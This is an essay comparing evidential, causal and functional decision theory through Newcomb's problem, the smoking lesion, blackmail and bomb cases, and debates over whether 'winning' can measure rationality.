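In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose she is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take both.

An agent who follows EDT works out how much money she should expect, given each choice:

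V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

An agent who follows CDT reasons that her choice can't change what is in the opaque box. If p is her probability that the million is there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever p is.

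The two sides disagree only about what to do once the predictor has acted. They agree that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, which Schwarz calls uncontroversial. With these numbers, a CDT agent who otherwise expects to take both boxes would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forces her to leave the $1,000 behind.

The verdict in favor of two boxes gives little support to CDT, since philosophers developed the theory partly to make sense of that verdict. People also disagree about the verdict, so a case with an agreed verdict would make a better test. Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, remarks in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that people around LessWrong are surprised that Newcomb's problem was the original motivation for CDT, because they now count the problem against the theory.

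### The smoking lesion

Smoking causes cancer in the real world, but in the hypothetical case described in the forum entry *Smoking Lesion*, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Among people who have the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people who lack it. The agent would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer. Should she smoke?

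Say that half of all people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent, and cancer is worth −100. It follows that 80% of smokers have the lesion, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of them get cancer. Among non-smokers the figure is 26%. EDT therefore seems to advise against smoking:

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

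V(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

An agent who follows CDT uses the probability she assigned to having the lesion before choosing, which is 0.5. That gives her a 50% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining is worth −50. Smoking is worth 10 points more however likely the lesion is.

Abstaining from smoking gives the agent better news about her genes but doesn't improve them. DiGiovanni, in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, shares the common intuition that she should smoke, and suggests that people have it because decisions aren't about "managing the news". But he also has a strong intuition that one should cooperate with one's twin, which also looks like managing the news. So even someone with firm verdicts on both cases has to decide which one to explain away.

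### The tickle defense

Defenders of EDT reply that the agent knows more than these statistics. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If the agent feels this craving, or "tickle", she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. As *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* explains, cancer correlates with enjoying smoking, and an agent who would enjoy it has that trait whether or not she smokes.

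Suppose all smokers have the craving, a few people with the craving abstain, and the lesion affects smoking only through the craving. Then 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. An agent who notices the craving in herself faces a 74% chance of cancer either way. Smoking is worth 10 − 74 = −64 to her and abstaining is worth −74, so under EDT she smokes.

If the lesion works like this, the original calculation misdescribed the case by leaving out the agent's craving, since EDT requires her to use everything she knows. The correction uses the same formula and adds no special clause about lesions, so it isn't just an ad hoc fix. Demski gives another reason to think the story is badly posed. If everyone followed EDT and abstained, people with the lesion would smoke no more than other people, and the correlation that was supposed to make them abstain would disappear.

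The tickle defense assumes that the agent knows her own desires. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, thinks a decision-maker needs this knowledge to apply the theory. Schwarz disagrees in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book. He argues that a decision theory requires only that the agent choose a suitable act, which she may do without knowing how much she values each outcome. He also sees no good reason to think that rational people must have full information about their desires. If he is right, the tickle defense shows that EDT gives good advice to people who know their own desires well, but leaves open what it advises for other people.

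The tickle defence can also lead EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor relies on a brain scan, and that the agent can feel the trait the scan detects. Taking one box then gives her no further evidence that the million is there, so under EDT she takes both. As Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, several authors have tried to reconcile EDT with two-boxing, including Richard Jeffrey, who formulated the theory. But a supporter who cites one-boxers' winnings as evidence for EDT can't do the same. She has to hold that the craving accounts for the whole correlation in the smoking case, while in Newcomb's problem the prediction tracks the agent's final choice, even if she changes her mind. That position is reasonable, but it makes EDT's advice depend on how the predictor works, which most versions of the problem don't specify.

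### Variants that escape the defense

In Demski's version of the smoking lesion, the agents can't feel a tickle. A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. "Smoke-lovers" value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1. Each robot uses its values to calculate what to do, but it has no beliefs about what those values are and can't observe its own calculation. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100.

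The robots follow EDT, except that each has a small chance, say 1%, of smoking as an experiment. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than that, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would have no reason to abstain. If they always smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence that the hunter was coming. With Demski's values, they settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover by 0.1, just enough for the bad news about the hunter to offset the pleasure of smoking. Under CDT they would always smoke, and the hunter would destroy the same robots.

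This does look like a mistake on EDT's part, though Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed. Johannes Treutlein replied that the same kind of ignorance also causes problems for CDT. In another participant's retelling of his example, a magic sword helps good people do heroic things and curses evil people with lasting itchiness. People don't know whether they themselves are good or evil. By a good person's values, taking the sword is worth 10 if the taker is good and −90 if the taker is evil. An evil person has no reason to take it. If the odds are even, a good agent who follows CDT values taking the sword at −40 and leaves it. A good agent who follows EDT treats taking it as evidence that she is good, and takes it. Treutlein thought CDT failed here, while the other participant thought CDT got it right. They agreed on the numbers and the set-up, which suggests that intuitions about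 agents so ignorant of themselves aren't reliable enough to decide between the theories. Demski later reports, in *CDT=EDT?*, that he found grounds to reject all the arguments that had seemed to him to favor CDT.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a variant for an AI that knows its own values perfectly. The AI trades stocks and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the AI, may write to ask for $1 million. She writes only if there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that there is no scandal, so an AI that follows EDT pays. Knowing its values doesn't help, because the evidence comes from the researcher's prediction of the act itself. An AI that follows CDT refuses, since paying can't prevent a scandal.

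Before any letter arrives, an AI that would refuse to pay expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000 to scandals. One that would pay expects to lose the same amount to scandals and another $996,000 to the researcher. So followers of EDT are poorer in this case.

### A hidden assumption about evidence

Opponents of CDT have counterexamples too, and one of them shows how an unstated assumption can decide a test. In Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's case *The Frustrater*, an agent chooses a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor foresaw that she would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other and nothing in the one she would take. If he foresaw that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

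People who take a box nearly always get nothing, so Spencer and Wells judge that the agent should take the envelope. An agent who follows CDT never takes it. The boxes contain $100 between them, so their expected values add up to $100 whatever probabilities she assigns to the predictions. At least one box must therefore have an expected value of $50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's $40.

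This argument assumes that she has definite probabilities for the predictions. Some philosophers hold that evidence can be too unspecific to justify any. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No particular number seems right for how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be toothpaste. If the evidence of the agent facing the Frustrater is just as unspecific, CDT's formula lacks the probabilities it needs, so it doesn't tell her to take a box, and the counterexample fails.

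She could try to get the missing probabilities from her confidence about her own choice. But if she is confident that she will take the red box, she should expect the money to be in the blue one and take that instead, which undermines her original confidence.

The reply has a drawback, because the same reasoning leaves CDT's formula without an answer in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can handle Newcomb's problem by adding a rule that an option is irrational if another option beats it under every assignment of probabilities. Taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 under every assignment. The rule doesn't help with the Frustrater, where neither box beats the envelope under every assignment. A rule that compares worst cases could recommend the envelope, but it would be an addition to CDT. Whether the Frustrater refutes CDT therefore depends on a question about evidence that CDT doesn't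 settle.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose a hundred one-boxers and a hundred two-boxers face Newcomb's problem. The one-boxers leave with about $99 million in total and the two-boxers with about $1.1 million. One-boxers cite this difference as evidence that two-boxing is not the smart choice, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis defended two-boxers by arguing that they never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He didn't expect this argument to convince one-boxers, and he explained why it shouldn't.

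He asked whether everyone could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that she will leave the million exactly when she predicts the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. This leads to a contradiction in every case. If the irrational choice is taking one box, then taking one box is near-certain evidence of a million, which makes it rational by EDT's standard. The same happens if the irrational choice is taking both boxes. If the two choices tie, she never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and they don't tie.

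By EDT's standard, a predictor can't openly reward irrationality, because announcing a large reward for a choice makes that choice rational. One-boxers can consistently reject the two-boxers' excuse, and two-boxers can consistently keep offering it, so Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Some people who discussed the proof with him suggested that an agent already certain of taking both boxes has no probability for what would follow if she took one. Lewis replied that someone certain of what she will do is no longer deliberating.

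Wells shows how easily the argument from winnings assumes its conclusion. One-boxers sometimes argue that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return, but an option's expected return, in their sense, is its value under EDT's formula, so their premise restates the theory. He thinks they do better to argue that one-boxers get richer and that the best explanation for this is that they choose well.

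Wells then offers a rival explanation of the one-boxers' wealth. In his case *Bluecomb*, an observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tended to take one box and everyone else took both, the one-boxers would be much richer because of their eye color, even though each of them gave up $1,000. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem similarly owe their wealth to whatever trait the predictor detects.

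A supporter of EDT can point out that people in Bluecomb already know their own eye color, so their choice gives them no new evidence and under EDT they take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is her evidence about what the predictor detected. Whether the million counts as luck or as a result of choosing well depends on whether an agent may take credit for something that correlates with her choice but she doesn't cause. That was the original disagreement, so the winnings don't help resolve it. Adam Bales's *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the argument from winnings fails to settle the debate over CDT.

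### Winnings when everyone has the same chances

Wells allows that winnings are sometimes evidence of good choices. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and agents can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who buy it lose $2,000. Everyone had the same chance of getting the check, so the best explanation of the gap is that the buyers chose badly.

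To test EDT with equal chances, Wells adds a predictor and a light. After the coin settles what is in the box, the predictor predicts whether the agent will buy. If the box contains the check and she predicted "free", she turns the light on. If it contains the bill and she predicted "buy", she turns the light off. In the other two cases, she decides by another coin toss. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

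If the predictor is perfect, an agent who has looked at the light assigns these values under EDT:

| What she sees | Buy for $3,000 | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

When the light is on, for instance, buying proves that the box contains the check, since the light would be off if the box contained the bill and she had been predicted to buy. So she will buy whatever she sees, although buying loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this and pays the fee not to look, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The contents of the box don't depend on what kind of agent faces it, but an agent who follows CDT looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

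Ahmed objects that the two agents aren't in equivalent situations, because each knows which theory she will follow later, so they start with different evidence. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the EDT agent expects a full box and the CDT agent an empty one. If this difference makes it unfair to compare the agents' winnings, supporters of EDT can't use that comparison in Newcomb's problem, where they wanted to use it.

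Weatherson also constructs a game to which the objection doesn't apply. Chooser sees a fair coin land and says "up" or "down". Demon hasn't seen the coin but has almost perfectly predicted Chooser's plan, and he then guesses how the coin landed. If Demon can't infer anything about the coin from Chooser's word, or if the word isn't what he predicted, he guesses at random. The table gives Chooser's payoffs.

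| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends "up". On tails, an agent who follows EDT compares two plans that Demon will have foreseen. If she says "up", he learns nothing and guesses, which gives her 34 on average. If she says "down", he knows that the coin landed tails, and she gets 44, so she says "down". But Demon can then also tell when the coin landed heads, so she gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall.

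Causal theorists disagree about such cases. Weatherson finds four families of theory that all recommend taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem but differ here. On Dmitri Gallow's theory, Chooser says "up" on tails as well. Demon then guesses at random on every round, and Chooser averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall.

Weatherson doesn't take this as a victory for Gallow, who still does worse in Newcomb's problem. If we replace the 400 in the table with any positive number below 60, the EDT agent does better, although neither agent chooses differently. The theories disagree only about what to do on tails, and the number we changed is a payoff on heads. So which agent wins more depends on a payoff that, on both theories, is irrelevant to the disputed choice.

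### Fair and unfair problems

Anyone who appeals to winnings has to exclude some problems as unfair. A predictor could pay $1,000 to everyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else, and nobody would count that in CDT's favor. A natural proposal is that a problem is fair if the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on which theory leads her to do it. The correct theory would then be one that no other theory outperforms in any fair problem.

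In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) argues that no theory can meet this standard. In the counterexample to a given theory X, an agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

Whatever X recommends, some rival theory outperforms it. If X recommends the transparent box, the opaque one contains $2,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box instead gets $1,000 more. If X recommends the opaque box, it is empty, and anyone who takes the transparent box instead gets $1,000 more. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a theory that requires the transparent one does at least as well as X and sometimes better.

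The problem seems fair under the natural proposal. Whoever set it up had to work out what X recommends, but didn't need to know which theory the agent follows or predict what she will do. If X's advice depends on her initial beliefs, they also had to take those into account. The boxes contain the same amounts for everyone, so followers of X can't complain, as two-boxers do, that others had better options.

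Followers of X can reply that they face a different problem from their rivals, because they have different beliefs about themselves. Skalse distinguishes three ways two decision situations can match. They are physically equivalent if the same acts lead to the same results, experientially equivalent if the agents have observed the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probabilities to everything. If a follower of X and a rival each know their own theory, their situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the counterexample fails, and so does the usual comparison in Newcomb's problem whenever the one-boxer and the two-boxer can predict their own choices.

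Followers of X could say instead that taking the transparent box is the right choice for them, because they would get nothing if X recommended the opaque one. But the rival who gets $2,000 doesn't seem to have chosen wrongly either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

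An appeal to winnings can survive this if it sets a lower standard than winning in every fair problem, such as doing well across a broad range of them. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, applies a test of this kind to EDT and finds that its winnings in Newcomb problems don't vindicate it, because its success doesn't generalize. But someone still has to choose the range, and a range full of Newcomb problems will favor different theories from one full of problems about scheming stock analysts.

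### No neutral measure

Caspar Oesterheld argues that even for a single problem, there is no agreed way to say which decision theory does better. He thinks that choosing a measure of performance is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, and that each plausible measure corresponds to a plausible theory.

Two ways of collecting data on Newcomb's problem illustrate this. One is to let people choose, then record their winnings. The other is to have an experimenter toss a coin after the prediction and make each person take one box or both depending on how it lands. Suppose the predictor can't foresee the toss and has filled half of the opaque boxes.

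| How people come to choose | Average for one box | Average for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| They decide for themselves | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| A coin toss decides for them | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT's supporters will cite the top row and CDT's the bottom one. Medical researchers prefer the method behind the bottom row because they want to know what a treatment causes. One-boxers can object that the coin toss removes the link between choice and prediction that the problem is about. We can't say which row measures success without a view about whether that link should matter to the agent.

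Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* offers a measure of rationality that favors causal decision theory. In a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than the wealth she ends up with. Two-boxers do well by this measure because they never leave the $1,000 behind, but nobody who favored one-boxing would have chosen it.

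*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) extends the criticism to other senses of "winning". If winning means never choosing a plan that is certain to do worse than another, many incompatible ways of forming beliefs and making decisions pass the test. If it means performing well in the long run, the supporting results assume unlimited attempts with feedback, and some decisions come only once. If it means having worked in the past, we need a reason to expect the same mechanisms to work in the future, and past success can't supply that reason without a regress. If it means acting as seems obviously right, as when people say that refusing the stock researcher "wins", then calling an act "winning" is just giving a verdict on the case.

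In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni hold that any useful standard of performance has to rest on principles that people accept for other reasons, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. They compare this to ethics, where people can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling. One reader fairly objected that nobody thinks avoiding bad plans settles every choice, but the main claim doesn't depend on anyone thinking so. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws the stronger conclusion that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. The lack of a neutral measure doesn't establish that, since there might still be a right answer about which of the principles behind the measures to accept.

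The appeal to winnings in Newcomb's problem is circular if it is meant to convince someone who rejects EDT's way of calculating expected value. The winnings add nothing to the expected values EDT already assigns, which are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Used this way, winnings are no better as evidence than the verdict, and they are easier to mistake for a neutral fact.

Other comparisons are not circular. When nothing outside the agent's control correlates with her choice, as in Wells's simple coin toss, the rival measures agree, and a theory that recommended buying the box would have a serious problem. EDT and CDT both pass such tests.

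We can also judge each theory by its own standard. At the start of Wells's game with the light, an EDT agent would pay up to $3,000 to keep herself from looking, because by EDT's formula she disapproves beforehand of the choice she would make by the same formula after looking. A CDT agent about to face Newcomb's predictor would pay up to $979,000 to commit herself to taking one box. Treating these payments as a flaw assumes that a rational agent shouldn't need protection from her later self, which defenders of either theory can deny. Weatherson notes that his argument against using winnings as evidence doesn't apply to theories such as Levinstein and Soares's, which aren't consequentialist in his sense.

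## Functional decision theory: a theory defended by its verdicts

Levinstein and Soares looked for cases that would divide readers less than Newcomb's problem does. They wanted "more univocal intuitive verdicts", which they treat as "probative data" for choosing between theories. They conclude that EDT and CDT each get some of these cases wrong and FDT gets them all right. Much of the published argument for FDT takes this form, and critics have answered with cases of their own.

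### The choice as the output of a function

An FDT agent treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A twin or a predictor may compute the same function, just as two calculators may compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call the resulting link *subjunctive dependence*. Causal dependence is a special case of it. If a scribe writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively.

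On the agent's map of what depends on what, the function's output is a single node, which she sets to each act in turn.

When a letter arrives, a CDT agent updates her beliefs and then compares her acts, whereas an FDT agent keeps her earlier beliefs and changes the node she sets to the one representing what the function returns *given the letter*. If the sender predicted that output before deciding whether to write, the agent can conclude that there would have been no letter if she responded differently.

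Since the function has only one output, every other output she considers is logically impossible, like a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

### The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy

The table shows the agent's payoffs in the twin case, where the twin is her exact copy.

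| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent compares the two amounts within each column and defects. An FDT agent considers only the top left and bottom right cells, because the other two would require the same function to return two different answers. She compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

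CDT's defenders object that an agent who cooperates with her copy in the prisoner's dilemma has chosen a dominated act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that which act is dominated depends on what one holds fixed. Defecting dominates if the copy's act is held fixed, but cooperating dominates if the match between the two acts is. They conclude that dominance can't settle the dispute. They are right, but then FDT's own version of dominance is no evidence for FDT.

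The agent doesn't need to be sure she is facing a copy. Let r be the probability that the other player computes the same function, and suppose the two choices are otherwise unrelated. Cooperating is then better by $1,000,000r − $1,000, so she should cooperate whenever r is above 0.1%. The calculation assumes there is a fact about whether two people compute the same function.

### XOR blackmail and the rest of the list

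EDT also recommends cooperating with a copy, so FDT's supporters need a different case against EDT. They use XOR blackmail, a version of the letter to the stock-trading AI in which the possible disaster is termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. The honest predictor asks for $1,000. As before, the letter arrives only if there are termites or the agent will pay, but not both (logicians call this "XOR").

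Once the letter arrives, EDT values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so an agent who follows it pays. An agent who follows FDT compares the average loss from each policy, judged before the letter arrives. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. A policy of refusing loses $100,000 on average. A policy of paying loses the same $100,000 to termites, plus $1,000 in the nine cases out of ten without them, for an average of $100,900, so she refuses.

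Levinstein and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defense doesn't apply to it, and they think such cases show that EDT is "fatally flawed".

CDT also recommends refusing, so the case against CDT rests on Death in Damascus. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will look, based on a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find her in either city, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

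A CDT agent who expects to stay thinks she should flee, and one who expects to flee thinks she should stay. On James Joyce's account of CDT, she settles at 50.05% confidence that she will stay. Staying then seems to be worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and fleeing seems to be worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500. Someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If she uses it to choose between staying and fleeing, she has a real 50% chance of living. By CDT's calculation, using the coin is worth $499,500 minus the $1 price, so she turns it down and dies.

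MIRI's *New paper* (2017) scores CDT as failing in Death in Damascus, Newcomb's problem, the twin case and four further dilemmas, and EDT as succeeding in all of these but failing in XOR blackmail. Few defenders of either theory would accept this scoring. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. The coin in Death in Damascus is the most damaging case for CDT, because the agent herself believes that it would give her an even chance of survival and that she will otherwise die.

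### The bomb

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how following FDT can lose an agent money. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. Someone who would pay loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses even when the program is already running, losing $1,000,000 to save $1,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result.

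In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in Left, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and would put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

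| What the agent does on seeing a bomb | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | There was no bomb, and she pays nothing | She burns to death |
| Takes Right | She pays $100 | There was no bomb, and she pays nothing |

Let D be the cost to her, in dollars, of burning to death. A disposition to take Left costs D/10^24 on average, and a disposition to take Right costs almost exactly $100. Under FDT, she takes Left unless D is more than 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. EDT and CDT take what she can see as given, so they compare D with $100 and recommend Right.

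Critics call FDT's advice absurd because the agent gains nothing by following it. She knows that the prediction was wrong if she takes Left, and her choice can no longer influence anyone else's behavior. MacAskill argues that any plausible theory should tell an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring to take the best one, and that FDT's advice breaks this rule. He thinks the verdict is much worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends, so FDT fails if theories are judged by their verdicts on cases.

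Abram Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. The story implies that people disposed to take Left almost never see a bomb, and Demski compares the complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet foolish. He also holds that a decision problem is incomplete until it specifies how agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent's response across all the outcomes of that process.

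The comparison with the gambler leaves out the important fact that he has already lost his money, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. Demski's principle about how agents get into a problem is a better reply because it isn't specific to the bomb case. But it amounts to saying that agents should choose by the beliefs they held beforehand, which contradicts MacAskill's rule.

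Another participant pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a visible bomb means the predictor erred, and even an updateless agent may take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person might reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is simulated, but taking Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. The participant thought UDT couldn't accommodate this selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". Someone replied that even a selfish person would have committed to Left before opening her eyes. The participant agreed, but had no answer to a person who says she made no such commitment.

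### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, recommended major revisions, and later published his objections. In his simplest case, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a situation again. The blackmailer almost always predicts correctly who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since she is already being blackmailed and her choice can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

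His case *Procreation* relies on how an FDT agent considers what would follow if the function returned a different answer to everyone who runs it. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a miserable life with children 60, and never having existed 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended childlessness, there would be a 50% chance that she would never have been born. Childlessness then has an expected value of 50 and having children 60, so FDT recommends having children. But she already exists, so she would get 100 by staying childless.

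One commenter replied that if predictions are perfect, the cases where FDT agents do worse can't occur, and if predictions are only good, those cases are rare. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare theories across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He couldn't prove that his measure was the right one, and he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation.

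Another defender suggested that a person holding a blackmail letter may be only a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is imagining. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

He also suggests getting the benefits of cooperation another way, by changing what agents want. If the agent in the twin case values her copy's money as much as her own, cooperating is the better act under CDT too, because it raises their combined payoff from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the copy cooperates and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the copy defects. Similarly, a proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in is a poor target for blackmail. This explains why it can be useful to be someone who cooperates or resists threats, but it doesn't help a purely selfish agent who faces her copy.

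Schwarz's technical objection is that FDT requires agents to reason from impossible suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent who supposes that her function returns something it doesn't can derive that the predictor's box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square. FDT needs a rule that permits the first conclusion and blocks the others, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't have one. Their point that mathematicians also reason from false assumptions helps only a little, because a mathematician who assumes a false conjecture hopes to reach a contradiction and then stops, whereas the FDT agent has to go on and calculate expected utilities. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing rule.

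### Is the agent an algorithm?

FDT's verdict on the twin case depends on the idea that the agent chooses for every instance of her algorithm. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni doubts that he is an algorithm, since he seems to be a human being. He suspects that many supporters accepted this view of themselves because they already wanted to cooperate with their copies. He cites Levinstein and Soares, who tell readers to think of themselves as instantiating an algorithm and then argue mainly from cases.

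The picture has some content of its own, because it produces unwanted verdicts as well as wanted ones. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one was a main motive for the theory.

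Demski's response further supports the charge. He allows that FDT's supporters might accept two-boxing here, but he is also happy to treat such cases as further requirements that an account of logical counterfactuals should meet. Then the desired verdicts help determine what depends on the algorithm, so they can't also be evidence that the account is correct.

MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours wouldn't and omits it where ours would show one. The two machines compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill thinks only our interpretation settles which is right. If so, interpretation also settles whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm,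 and therefore how many boxes she should take. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations are, and say they speak of a shared function only to simplify the exposition.

Kocurek remarks in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that little is said about what it means to have a decision algorithm, and roughly treats it as a rule that describes how an agent is disposed to decide. This reading avoids the problem of interpretation, but it weakens the argument for cooperating with a twin. If a predictor has examined the agent's dispositions, her prediction would have been different if those dispositions had been different. But a twin in another room has her own dispositions, and without some further connection, they would have been the same even if the agent's had been different.

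The picture would have independent support if philosophers found an account of when two physical systems run the same algorithm, and the account was convincing for reasons unrelated to twins and predictors. Demski thinks we need such an account anyway, because if what a creature feels depends on the computation its brain performs, there must be facts about which computation that is. Such an account would answer MacAskill's worry about the calculators. It wouldn't by itself show that a person should choose as if she controlled every instance of her computation, because two copies could share every thought and still be two people, each able to move only her own hand.

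Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more generally that a rational agent should act as she would have committed herself to act, and that she should never pay to avoid information. An EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, while an FDT agent would not. But these arguments support choosing policies in advance, which an agent can do without believing that she is an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that both arguments are persuasive because FDT agents achieve higher utility, and CDT's defenders dispute that measure of rationality.

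### Dai's reservation about logical counterfactuals

Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as a generalization of Wei Dai's UDT. Dai didn't mind people calling FDT a version of UDT, but he declined to co-author the FDT paper because he didn't want to endorse FDT as the best current theory. His reason was that FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, which he thought might be unnecessary. An agent might instead ask what is likely *given* that her algorithm returns a certain output, just as an EDT agent asks what is likely given her act.

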